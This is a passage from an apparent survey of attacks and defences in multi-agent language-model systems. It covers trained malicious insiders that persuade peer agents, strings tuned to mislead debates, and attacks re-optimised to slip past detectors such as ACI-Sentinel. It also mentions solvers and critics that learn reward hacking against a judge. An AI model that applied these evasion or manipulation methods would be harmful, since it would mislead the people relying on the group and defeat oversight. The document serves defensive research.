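2. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. If Aᵣ is the set of agents that support answer r, and Cᵢ is the confidence of agent i, it picks the r with the largest (1/|Aᵣ|) Σ Cᵢ, summed over the agents in Aᵣ. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

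With six malicious agents out of seven, the hidden-layer version gave the correct group answer to every question in all seven network arrangements, both on GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions, and on XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. It did the same with fourteen malicious agents out of fifteen. The prompted version was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions but only 20% to 40% of the XSTest questions.

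These "malicious" agents were weaker models, not instructed to mislead anyone. In the prompted version, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and all received the same ordinary request to solve the problem. In the hidden-layer version, the honest agent was Llama 3.1 8B and the malicious ones were Llama 3 8B. The attack strategies Zheng and colleagues list differ only in where they place the weaker models in the network. For each dataset, they chose ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong.

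The classical bound has to hold for every possible behaviour of the faulty members, including coordinated lies. The experiment covers only one behaviour, in which a weak model makes honest mistakes and honestly signals its doubts. CP-WBFT can exceed n/3 because it uses those signals, so the result does not contradict the bound.

In the mathematics tests of the prompted version, an average of 59% to 70% of the seven agents, depending on the network, were correct before they exchanged answers. If only the one honest agent had been right, the figure would have been 14%, so on average more than half of the six "malicious" agents must have answered correctly. A plain majority vote might therefore have done well too.

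In the harder hidden-layer tests, only one of the seven agents started with the correct answer, and the method still picked it out. This worked because the last stage is a single calculation over all the agents' answers, which no agent in the experiment could tamper with. When a weaker model sat at the centre of a star network, only two of the seven agents held the right answer after the exchange, but the calculation still chose it. Classical protocols cannot rely on such a trusted calculation. If they could, a simple majority vote would tolerate any number of faulty members below half. Tolerating more than half requires further evidence of who is right, and this method uses confidence.

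An agent could exploit the rule by lying about its confidence. Suppose six benign agents give the right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9, and one malicious agent gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1. If all the agents can read one another's answers, the six adopt the wrong answer in the first stage. The prompted version can therefore fail with one malicious agent in seven, even though the classical bound allows more.

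The hidden-layer version is harder to fool in this way because it doesn't use the confidence an agent states. An attacker who controls only the text an agent reads would have to find wrong answers that the model produces with apparent certainty, but one who runs the model could report false activations. Zheng and colleagues tested neither case, so their experiment is evidence that confidence can separate strong models from weak ones on selected questions, but it doesn't establish that a system can tolerate six malicious agents out of seven.

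### New defences against the same attackers

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its datasets and attack instructions from G-Safeguard. Unlike G-Safeguard, its defence looks separately for "infected" agents, which the attacker doesn't control and which answered correctly at first but later switched to a wrong answer. Infected agents keep spreading the error after the original attacker has gone. When the defence dealt only with attackers, the final failure rate was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when it also dealt with infected agents.

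INFA-Guard therefore estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It compares an agent's latest message with its previous one to detect a change in stance. Because infection has to come from a neighbour, the detector is penalised during training if it labels an agent infected when none of its neighbours looks like an attacker or another infected agent. After each round, INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the replies of agents it labels infected.

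On CSQA with agents built on Qwen3-235B, the failure rate after three rounds was 79% without a defence, 26% with G-Safeguard and 13% with INFA-Guard. For tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 68%, 13% and 2%. INFA-Guard's gains over G-Safeguard are large, but the tests used the same attacker that G-Safeguard had been built to catch.

SAIGuard checks each message before it reaches its recipient. It encodes every agent's state as numbers, adds the message to the recipient's state, and uses a graph neural network to estimate how the effect would spread through the group. A second network, trained only on discussions without an attack, then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It reconstructs unusual states less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error may indicate an attack.

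SAIGuard sets the threshold for that error from the clean discussions. It raises an alarm when the error exceeds m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, where m is the median error in those discussions and MAD is the median distance of the errors from m. It blocks the flagged message if the message came from outside, or asks the sender to rewrite it if someone changed it on the way. Because SAIGuard blocks messages rather than agents, the group keeps all its members.

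Shi and colleagues reuse the prompt attack on GSM8K and the tool and memory attacks, and add a fourth, in which an attacker replaces messages between benign agents with malicious ones. Averaged over the four attacks and four networks, the attack success rate was 34.6% without a defence, 17.4% with G-Safeguard, 16.5% with the best earlier defence and 5.4% with SAIGuard, which reduced it to zero for the message-replacement attack.

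SAIGuard was trained without seeing any attacks, so it cannot have memorised the stock ones. The result still depends on those attacks producing unusual states. A message that misled the agents reading it while keeping the error below the threshold would go undetected, and Shi and colleagues did not search for such a message.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, change the attack as well as the defence. Each malicious agent reads its allies' latest replies, and a language model judges whether their arguments are strong. If they are, the agent endorses them to create a false impression of consensus; otherwise, it tries a new argument. Luo and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but its rules do not depend on the defence, so it is a reactive attack by cooperating agents.

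The STAR defence uses a language model to check each agent's response sentence by sentence. The model labels each sentence correct or wrong, rates its confidence in that label and writes a correction for any error. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence ratings for its sentences labelled wrong. When the score passes a threshold, STAR inserts the corrections into the agent's response and excludes the agent from the final vote. With GPT-5 Nano agents on MMLU, the cooperating attackers reduced the group's accuracy to 39%, and STAR raised it to 80%. G-Safeguard reached 70% in the same test, but it beat STAR by 52% to 41% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

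Luo and colleagues' figures also show that an attack that does more harm to an undefended group can do less harm to a defended one. They compared cooperating attackers with independent ones on three models and three question sets. Without a defence, the group did worse against cooperating attackers in eight of the nine combinations. With G-Safeguard, it did better against them in seven of the nine. On CSQA with GPT-5 Nano, the undefended group answered 16.5% of questions correctly against independent attackers and 8% against cooperating ones, while the group with G-Safeguard answered 34% and 45% correctly. Some of the other gaps are only a few points and may be due to chance. G-Safeguard may work better against cooperating attackers because agents that endorse one another are easier to detect, but an attacker tuned against it might learn to avoid such endorsements.

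The attackers in these five studies had no information about the defence:

| Defence | Attacker used | What the attacker knew | Defence-adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Language models with fixed instructions, hidden tool instructions or false passages | The question or task, the supplied material and neighbours' messages | None in the 2025 preprint |
| CP-WBFT | Weaker language models without hostile instructions | The question and neighbours' answers | None |
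| INFA-Guard | The same attackers as for G-Safeguard | The same as for G-Safeguard | None |
| SAIGuard | Three of the same attacks, plus replaced messages | The same, plus the messages it intercepted | None |
| STAR | Independent and cooperating language models with fixed instructions | The question, earlier rounds, and neighbours' and allies' messages | None in the main comparison |

The pattern extends beyond these five. The survey *Agentic AI Security* found that most evaluations of agents in effect assume an adversary that is unaware of the defence.

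### The case for shared attacks

Researchers have a good reason to reuse attacks when they compare defences. Shi and colleagues give every defence the same number of agents, roles and networks to make the comparison fair. If each defence faced a different attacker, a low attack success rate might mean a strong defence or just a poor attack. Using the same attacks for every defence removes that doubt, and it takes much less work than designing a new attack for each one.

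Shared attacks can also expose weak defences. Zhou and colleagues tested seven defences on CSQA with Qwen3-235B agents. Five of them, including the Challenger and Inspector critics, left the failure rate between 73% and 78%, compared with 79% with no defence. Testing these five against a tailored attacker is unnecessary, because they already fail against a simple one. The same test cannot establish that the two successful defences, G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard, are robust, because measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness.

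Some results carry over from one study to another. In random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents on CSQA, Wang and colleagues reported that G-Safeguard reduced the failure rate from 54% to 29%. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test and found a fall from 59% to 32%. Results for the tool attack were less consistent, with undefended failure rates of 26% in the original study and 68% in the later one for the same model and type of network. Using the same attack instructions is evidently not enough to make figures from different papers comparable, so the safest comparisons are between defences that one team tested side by side.

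Even those comparisons may favour some defences. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learn from labelled discussions with malicious agents, while the other five defences in Zhou and colleagues' test rely on access rules, interrogation or instructions to a critic. Part of these two detectors' lead may come from having seen such attacks in training. That cannot be the only reason a defence does well, because SAIGuard was trained without any attacks and had the lowest average attack success rate in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

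## How much more damage does an optimised agent do in a debate?

The malicious agents in the tests of G-Safeguard and its successors send the first argument they write. A simple improvement is to write several and send the most convincing. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches in three-round debates between two benign agents and a malicious one that had to defend a given wrong answer.

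In a small group, a malicious agent's vote does harm even before the agent persuades anyone. If three benign agents are each right with probability 0.8, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If one of the three is replaced by an agent that always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others must be right, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. The change in the group's accuracy from the first round to the last largely leaves out this effect, so it measures persuasion better than final accuracy does.

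An attacker with a fixed prompt lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 groups by 20 to 30 percentage points on four sets of questions. The attack did much less damage to GPT-4o groups, whose accuracy fell by about 6 points on two of the sets and rose by 3 and 9 points on the other two.

For the improved attack, Amayuelas and colleagues had a language model compare each candidate argument with a bare assertion of the correct answer. The attacker then sent the argument that the model was most likely to prefer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, selecting arguments this way turned GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5 points and increased GPT-3.5's loss from 25.6 to 32.4 points. Selection added about 7 points of damage in both cases, but part of that may be chance because the test used only 100 questions, each run five times.

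In the GPT-3.5 groups, the share of agents siding with the attacker rose by 30 percentage points during the debate when the attacker used the selected arguments, compared with 40 points under the fixed prompt. The selected arguments apparently drew more agents away from the correct answer but fewer towards the attacker's, possibly in part because they were selected for beating a bare assertion, while agents in a debate also read arguments for the correct answer.

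### Practising on a simulated debate

The selecting model judged each argument before anyone had replied to it. An attacker can instead tune its text in a simulated debate, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues did in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025). Their attacker is not one of the debating agents, but it knows the parameters of one of them and adds a tuned string to the input to mislead that agent. In the main test, two agents discuss whether a request is harmful, and the attack succeeds if they agree that a harmful request is safe.

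GCG, a standard search method, tunes the string on the known agent alone. M-Spoiler, the method Liu and colleagues propose, has the known agent debate a copy of itself that objects whenever the known agent gives the answer the attacker wants. Another copy picks the most stubborn of several objections. A string therefore scores well only if the known agent keeps calling the request safe despite the objections.

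The table gives attack success rates for strings tuned on Qwen2 and tested on pairs of Qwen2 and one other model. Without an attack, the rate never exceeded 2.5%.

| Second agent | GCG, no simulated debate | M-Spoiler, two simulated rounds | M-Spoiler, three simulated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 73% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 2 | 26% | 58% | 64% |
| Mistral | 15% | 20% | 48% |
| Guanaco | 7% | 15% | 10% |
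| Vicuna | 7% | 8% | 18% |

All three columns show optimised attackers, so the differences between them measure how much practising on a debate adds to tuning. That benefit depends heavily on the second agent, which the attacker knew nothing about. Attacks also succeeded less often as Liu and colleagues enlarged the group, up to 101 agents, because the attacker still misled only one agent and the group decided by majority vote.

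A filter that rejects improbable text worked against strings produced with GCG. It mostly failed against AutoDAN, a search method that produces more natural text and also works with M-Spoiler. An attacker who knew about the filter could usually get past it by using AutoDAN instead of GCG.

### A surrogate for the whole group

Ju and colleagues go further by training the malicious agent itself against a surrogate of the whole group. In their debates, three benign agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, discuss a question with this malicious insider for three rounds and then submit final answers. Two of the benign agents are told to be neutral and one to be extremely suggestible. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the experimenters randomly pick a wrong option for each question as the insider's target. The insider, built on the even smaller Qwen3-4B, always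 votes for the target and only has to write the arguments. Every attacker faced the same 400 test questions with three random seeds, for a total of 1,200 debates per attacker.

The surrogate is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 11,528 logged debates. Benign agents choose their words partly at random, so a real agent run again on the same messages repeats its recorded answer only 84.7% of the time after the first round. The surrogate matches the recorded answer 82.7% of the time.

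These predictions also help to show whether an attacker has anything to optimise. When an agent changed its answer, the surrogate, which uses both the agents' answers and their arguments, was right 66% of the time, compared with 46% for a predictor that used only the answers. If agents only counted answers, as in Choi and colleagues' model of debate, the answers alone would be enough to predict what they do next. The wording of an argument evidently makes a difference, at least to these agents.

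The insider's reward covers the whole debate and has two main parts. Let bᵢ(t) be the probability that benign agent i gives the target option at round t, and let Φ(t) be the average of bᵢ(t) over the three benign agents. In each round, the insider receives Φ(t+1) − Φ(t), the increase in that average. At the end of the debate, it receives +1 if most benign agents choose the target, −1 if most choose the correct option, and 0 otherwise.

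Ju and colleagues prepare and use the insider in four stages:

1. The untrained model writes several arguments for the same point in a debate. The surrogate predicts how far each would raise Φ, and training makes the model more likely to write arguments like the better ones.
2. The insider plays whole debates against copies of the surrogate, and reinforcement learning increases its expected reward.
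3. The insider debates the real agents, and the experimenters repeat the ranking and training of the first stage with arguments from those debates.
4. In the test debates, the insider writes eight arguments at each turn and sends the one for which the surrogate predicts the highest Φ. Ju and colleagues call this planning.

| Attacker | Accuracy of the benign agents |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained model with malicious instructions | 61.0% |
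| After training on ranked arguments | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.4% |
| After further training on real debates | 31.9% |
| With planning (the full attack) | 25.4% |

The untrained model, a reactive attacker of the usual kind, lowered the group's accuracy by 7.9 points. The full attack lowered it by 43.5 points, about five and a half times as much. The gap was even wider on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions not used in training, where the untrained attacker lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 80.3% and the full attack lowered it to 33.7%. Someone who tested the group on medical questions with only a prompted attacker would have concluded that a malicious member did little harm.

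Most of the extra damage comes from writing better arguments rather than choosing among them. Planning alone lowered accuracy to 55.2%, while training alone lowered it to 31.9%. The stage that used real debates lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, slightly more than reinforcement learning did, so practising on the surrogate was not a full substitute for debating the real group.

A shorter training run might not have revealed the effect of reinforcement learning. After 40 of the 200 training steps, benign accuracy under attack was 58.1%, slightly higher than before reinforcement learning began. By the end, it had fallen to 45.4%. Ju and colleagues ran the training only once, so this pattern may be partly due to chance, but accuracy was still falling when they stopped, and a longer run might have produced a stronger insider.

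The insider often argued crudely. It presented derivations that seemed to lead to the target option, asserted the answer with great confidence and claimed that the group had already agreed on it. In one debate about what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the insider claimed the answer was 12. A neutral agent that had correctly answered 10 switched to 12, saying it agreed with the insider's calculation.

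### Earlier trained persuaders

Ju and colleagues also tested five persuasion attacks from earlier work. The weakest, ToMAP, left the benign agents at 60.1% accuracy, about the same as the untrained model did, although its developers had trained it to anticipate an opponent's thinking. The best-of-several method from Amayuelas and colleagues, with ten candidate arguments, left them at 57.8%. The strongest was P-RL, a persuader that Bozdag and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to change a single listener's mind. P-RL reduced accuracy to 42.8%, but a monitoring model detected it far more often than it detected the new insider.

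The comparison is not entirely even, because P-RL and ToMAP run on an older 3-billion-parameter model, and P-RL reasons privately before each message and has no length limit. When both P-RL and the new insider were limited to one message of at most 200 tokens per turn, with no private reasoning or planning, P-RL reduced accuracy to 46.4% and the new insider reduced it to 31.9%. When P-RL planned with Ju and colleagues' surrogate, accuracy fell to 37.7%, still well above the 25.4% under the full attack.

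The new insider also had the advantage of being tested on a familiar dataset, since its training questions came from MMLU-Pro and P-RL's came from TruthfulQA. On 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen in training, the two were about equally effective. With planning, P-RL lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 20.4%, and the new insider lowered it to 18.9%. On MedQA, which was new to both, the new insider again did clearly more damage. Measured damage therefore depends on the attacker's training data, and an optimised attacker taken from another study may be far from the worst case for the group under test.

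The insider also needed far less live interaction than P-RL. It used 2,882 debates with the real group, in addition to the logged ones, while P-RL trained on about 52,000 live episodes with its target. Ju and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 logged debates would be enough, because a surrogate trained on that many predicted answers and guided planning almost as well as the original. They did not retrain the insider with this surrogate, so the estimate is only partly tested. An insider could plausibly collect that many debates after a while in a busy system.

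### Three filters in the number-line game

All of these debates were undefended. For defended groups, the clearest comparison between prompted and learned attackers comes from the number-line game. The three benign agents start at random positions between 0 and 20 and have ten rounds to agree. One has instructions to be stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral. In each round, every agent sends a short message and chooses its next position. Ju and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each attacker, and they adapted three defences that limit which messages a benign agent reads:

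- W-MSR comes from research on networks of machines that have to agree on a number. An agent ranks its neighbours' positions and ignores the F highest and the F lowest, where F is the number of malicious neighbours it has to withstand. With three neighbours and F = 1, it reads only the one in the middle.
- CP-WBFT, in this version, makes an agent ignore neighbours that are less confident than itself. The experimenters calculate confidence from the probability a model gives to the position it writes, so the insider cannot simply claim to be certain. They leave out the final step that picks one answer for the whole group, because it would produce an agreement in every game.
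- SAC, short for Self-Anchored Consensus, has a language model score each neighbour's reply and the agent's own reply from 0 to 1. The agent ignores up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours, but only those that score below its own reply.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, designed SAC because the original prompted version of CP-WBFT relies on the confidence that each sender reports. They tested both methods in groups of seven, with one malicious agent that answers wrongly and always reports a confidence of 1. When all seven could read one another's replies, the average accuracy of the four strongest agents on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17% with CP-WBFT, and from 83% to 82% with SAC. The four agents were built on GPT-5, so a single false confidence score was enough to mislead fairly capable models. The test is weaker evidence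 about SAC, which never uses the score that the attacker falsifies.

The learned insider is a harder test for all three filters. This table gives the share of games in which the benign agents agreed:

| Filter | No attack | Prompted attacker | Learned insider | Difference between attackers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 18.4 |
| W-MSR | Not measured | 46.9% | 23.3% | 23.6 |
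| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 41.4% | 13.8% | 27.6 |
| SAC | 25.1% | 29.4% | 13.7% | 15.7 |

Compared with no filter, CP-WBFT increases agreement by 9 points against the prompted attacker but makes no difference against the learned insider. W-MSR increases agreement by 14.5 points against the prompted attacker and by 9.3 against the learned insider. Testing with the prompted attacker therefore overstates both the group's robustness and the benefit of these two filters.

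The no-attack figures are less reliable than they look, because Ju and colleagues did not run W-MSR without an attack and instead repeat the undefended 45.8%. The true rate is probably higher, since groups using W-MSR agreed in 66.1% of games when the malicious agent moved at random. If the true rate is 66% or more, the 46.9% under the prompted attacker would be a serious loss rather than the complete protection that the 45.8% baseline suggests.

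The CP-WBFT results show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The rate under the prompted attacker is 41.4%, which is only 4 points below the undefended baseline but 30 points below the 71.5% measured with the filter and no attacker. SAC reduces agreement to 25.1% with no attacker present, so the prompted attacker seems to help the group when compared with that baseline. Comparing two attackers under the same filter avoids these problems because it needs no baseline.

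The size of the overstatement also depends on which static attacker a tester chooses. In the undefended game, an attacker that always moved to the end of the line farthest from the other agents' average position did more damage than the prompted language model. With the W-MSR defence in place, it reduced agreement to 36.5%. A tester who had tried both static attackers and reported the lower agreement rate would have overstated robustness by 13.2 points instead of 23.6.

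Optimising only the attacker's choice of position does little extra damage. Ju and colleagues trained another attacker to choose its position while a separate model wrote the accompanying message. This attacker reduced agreement to 23.2% in the undefended game and 35.0% with W-MSR, hardly better than the fixed rule. An attacker that also learned to write the message reduced agreement to 14.0% and 23.3%, respectively.

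The learned insider still reduced agreement when games could run for up to fifty rounds. In undefended games of this length with four benign agents, the group agreed 64.4% of the time without an attacker and 35.0% with the learned insider.

### The same filters in debate

Answer options have no order, so W-MSR needs a different rule in a debate. Each benign agent ignores the one dissenting neighbour whose answer has the least support. CP-WBFT and SAC work much as they do in the game. This time Ju and colleagues measured all the baselines, and no filter changed accuracy by more than about a point without an attack.

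| Filter | No attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |

The best filter restored only about half of the accuracy lost to the attack. Ju and colleagues did not run the prompted attacker against these filters in debate, so the results do not show how much a test with a fixed attacker would have overstated the filters' value.

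SAC did poorly even though it has a mathematical guarantee. Lee and colleagues assume that each reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours and that the network is (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Four agents that all read one another meet this robustness condition for F = 1. Under these assumptions, every reply an agent keeps is guaranteed to score at least as high as the lowest-scoring reply from a reliable agent.

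But a persuasive wrong argument can score well. The guarantee also counts honest mistakes as unreliable behaviour, and it allows only one unreliable agent. The insider is already that agent, so the guarantee no longer applies once any benign agent gets the answer wrong. This must happen often on MMLU-Pro, where these agents are wrong about 31% of the time without an attack.

### How far these figures can be trusted

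The insider never trained against the filters, so the defended figures may still overstate how well the filters work. The insider's random target answer also helps W-MSR, because the insider often starts as that answer's only supporter. An attacker that knew the rule might back a wrong answer that some benign agent already favoured.

CP-WBFT has a similar advantage. The insider's vote is filled in for it, so its model often gives that option a low probability, which is the signal the filter looks for. Even so, the filter helped least of the three. An attacker trained with the filter switched on might learn to avoid producing that signal too.

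Other features of the experiment probably make the attack look stronger than it would be elsewhere. The benign agents are small models, and their instructions limit them to arguments of one to three sentences, which leaves little room for checking a calculation. One of the three is also told to follow others. Its own errors cannot account for all the damage, because even if it went from always right to always wrong, average accuracy would fall by only 33.3 points, and the full attack lowered it by 43.5. But by repeating the wrong answer, it can also add to the pressure on the neutral agents. Ju and colleagues did not repeat the debate without it, so the size of this indirect effect is unknown.

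The attack's strength also varies between models. In the number-line game, Ju and colleagues tried the insider on six other models without retraining it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the insider cut agreement from 95.5% to 20.7%, while the prompted attacker cut it to 43.9%. With Gemma-3-12B, agreement fell only from 94.1% to 75.3%, and the insider did no better than attacks that need fewer resources. On Qwen2.5-14B, the prompted attacker was slightly stronger. These results show that an optimised attacker can lose its advantage on a new target, much as a static attacker can fail against a new defence. They don't show that Gemma is robust, because an insider trained on Gemma agents might do much better.

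The attack's effect also depends on the insider's place in the network. When the insider could reach only one stubborn agent at the centre of a star, the benign agents agreed slightly more often than without an attack. A test that isolates the attacker in this way may overstate the group's robustness.

### When both sides train

The attacks described so far optimise only the malicious side. Researchers who study debate as a way of supervising AI systems often optimise both sides. Two debaters argue before a judge, often a weaker model, and only the judge decides. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so greater persuasive skill does not necessarily favour the wrong answer.

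*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) argued that more persuasive debaters help a judge who lacks information that they have. Amayuelas and colleagues based their method of selecting arguments on that work. Selecting arguments this way can therefore help a judge when opponents use it against each other, but harm a group when only the malicious member uses it.

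Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when the debaters keep learning. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training. In the simplest version, only the solver argued its case. Its reward rose throughout training, but its accuracy eventually fell because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

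In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge then votes eight times on the solver's answer. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. One model plays both roles, so the two sides improve together. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic, and the solver kept its peak accuracy instead of losing it.

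That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. The critic recovered about 45% of the gain from training on correct answers. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for this.

When the solution is correct, the critic is an optimised attacker, because it gets a higher reward for persuading the judge to reject that solution. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts it. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned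 to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Training both sides can therefore protect a judge, but only if neither side finds a weakness that the other cannot counter.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the developer sets both players' rewards, and those rewards improved accuracy even when prompts told the model to behave badly. A malicious insider faces no such constraint, because the attacker who controls it sets its rewards and can keep training it after the benign agents have stopped. Peers in a debate are also both advocates and judges, so an agent that accepts a false argument then argues and votes for it.

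The 25.4% accuracy under the full attack was therefore measured with untrained benign agents facing a trained opponent. That is a realistic threat to a developer who builds a group from standard models and leaves it unchanged. Debate can achieve higher accuracy under attack if the benign agents also learn from attacked debates, which in Ju and colleagues' tests protected them far better than any of the filters.

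## Can critics and detectors catch an attacker that is tuned against them?

Filters limit which messages an agent reads. A developer can also try to find the malicious agent, or the harmful message, by looking for signs of an attack in what the agents write. Several kinds of defence do this:

- A critic judges whether a message or a proposed action is wrong or harmful. To get past it, an attacker can make its message look like careful work.
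- A monitor is a language model that reads the transcript of a discussion and names the agent it suspects. An attacker can imitate the way ordinary members argue.
- An anomaly detector turns messages into numbers and measures how far an agent differs from the rest of the group or from past discussions. An attacker can imitate the topic, length and style of benign messages.

Each defence in effect gives a message m a suspicion score s(m) and acts when the score exceeds a threshold τ. An adaptive attacker, which knows about the defence, looks for the most harmful message with s(m) ≤ τ, so the defence works only if no such message does much harm. Catching a static attacker shows only that the messages it writes score above τ. Lowering τ leaves an adaptive attacker fewer messages to choose from, but the defence then flags more benign agents too.

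### Critics and G-Safeguard in six existing systems

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,356 test cases for six widely used multi-agent systems. In most of these systems, the agents have different jobs. MetaGPT, for example, divides a programming task among a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. Each case pairs an ordinary task in mathematics, programming, science or medicine with an attack that has one of three goals. Hijacking makes the system do something the user did not ask for, disruption stops it from doing its task, and exfiltration makes it reveal confidential information. Only one agent in the system is malicious.

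An automated search refined the benchmark's 28 attacks. It starts from a hand-written attack, produces variants and runs each one on several of the systems. A language model then scores each variant for stealth (how ordinary its text looks) and harm (how far each system's response serves the attacker's goal). The search keeps the variant with the highest sum of stealth and average harm across those systems, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. After the search, An and colleagues froze the attacks and used them to test every defence, so the attackers are optimised, but not against any of the defences.

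Among the systems with complicated exchanges between agents, those with a critic were generally more secure. On programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini agents, hijacking succeeded in 20% of cases in CAMEL and 48% in AgentVerse, both of which have a critic. It succeeded in 81% of cases in AutoGen and in all cases in LLM Debate, neither of which has one. On mathematics, however, hijacking succeeded more often in AgentVerse (27%) than in LLM Debate (17%).

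CAMEL's low rate is also partly a sign of weakness. Without an attack, it solved 14% of the programming tasks, while the other five systems solved 51% to 58%. An and colleagues point out that a system this unreliable may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions. They also compared whole systems that differ in more than the critic, so the results do not show how much protection a critic adds by itself.

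How the critic communicates also seems to affect how far malicious content spreads. It spread less in CAMEL, where the critic's comments travel in one direction, than in AgentVerse, where the critic and the other agents exchange many messages. The critic can also be hijacked. In mathematics tasks, hijacking the critic did more harm than hijacking any other agent, with all three language models tested in CAMEL and with two of the three in AgentVerse. Adding a critic therefore adds an agent whose wrong judgements the others may follow.

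G-Safeguard, the detector that cuts off suspected agents, did much worse here than in its original tests. This table gives results on programming tasks in three of the systems for G-Safeguard and for ACI-Sentinel, a defence that An and colleagues propose. The last three columns are attack success rates.

| System and defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
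|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, no defence | 58% | 93% | 96% | 54% |
| AutoGen, G-Safeguard | 40% | 67% | 96% | 34% |
| AutoGen, ACI-Sentinel | 52% | 8% | 83% | 0% |
| AgentVerse, no defence | 60% | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| AgentVerse, G-Safeguard | 47% | 33% | 75% | 56% |
| AgentVerse, ACI-Sentinel | 62% | 12% | 74% | 9% |
| MetaGPT, no defence | 58% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| MetaGPT, G-Safeguard | 31% | 46% | 93% | 43% |
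| MetaGPT, ACI-Sentinel | 44% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

G-Safeguard made hijacking and exfiltration less likely, but disruption became more likely in two of the three systems, and all three solved fewer tasks when not under attack. An and colleagues attribute this to G-Safeguard being designed for groups in which all agents have the same role and decide the answer by majority vote. A group of eight interchangeable agents can do without one that the detector wrongly flags, but MetaGPT may have no program to deliver if the detector cuts off its only engineer.

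Other detectors had similar trouble. A classifier trained to spot prompt injections left the hijacking rate in AutoGen at 96%. An and colleagues explain that a malicious agent relies on the trust between agents, so its messages often lack the patterns such classifiers have learned and can look just like benign ones. AGrail, which adds repeated safety checks by a language model, reduced the hijacking rate in MetaGPT from 79% to 12%, but MetaGPT then solved only 7% of its tasks even when there was no attack.

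### What happened when the search included the defence

After each agent's turn, ACI-Sentinel uses a language model to copy out the parts of the message that bear directly on the user's request and discard the rest. It does not try to identify an attacker. This filtering should remove unrelated instructions, but a wrong solution to the task is relevant to the request, which may be why disruption still succeeded so often in AutoGen and AgentVerse.

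This defence also gives an attacker something to imitate, namely relevance to the task. An and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit that by running their search again on hijacking attacks, this time with ACI-Sentinel switched on:

| System | Original attacks | Attacks re-optimised against ACI-Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 6.67% | 36.67% |
| AgentVerse | 3.33% | 13.33% |
| MetaGPT | 0% | 10% |

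The attack success rate rose in all three systems, but the samples appear to be small. An and colleagues do not state how many cases they used, but every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 cases per system. If so, successful attacks rose from 2 to 11 in AutoGen, from 1 to 4 in AgentVerse and from 0 to 3 in MetaGPT. Chance could easily explain the increase in AgentVerse or MetaGPT. It is much less likely to explain the increase in AutoGen, or the increase across all three systems from 3 to 18 successes in about 90 cases.

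The success rates also leave out some of the damage, because they count only cases where the system did what the attacker wanted. In MetaGPT the re-optimised attacks succeeded in only 10% of cases, yet the share of tasks the system solved under attack fell from 43% to 13%. In AutoGen that share fell from 13% to zero.

Part of the increase may come from the additional search rather than from fitting the attacks to the defence. An and colleagues started from attacks they had already refined and do not report what the same number of extra rounds would have achieved without ACI-Sentinel. But their search had a fixed limit and no access to the models' internals, so a stronger attacker might have done better. Even the re-optimised attacks succeeded far less often than the benchmark's hijacking attacks did on undefended systems, so ACI-Sentinel probably protects against hijacking, though considerably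 less than the test with frozen attacks suggested.

### BlindGuard and a single adaptive prompt

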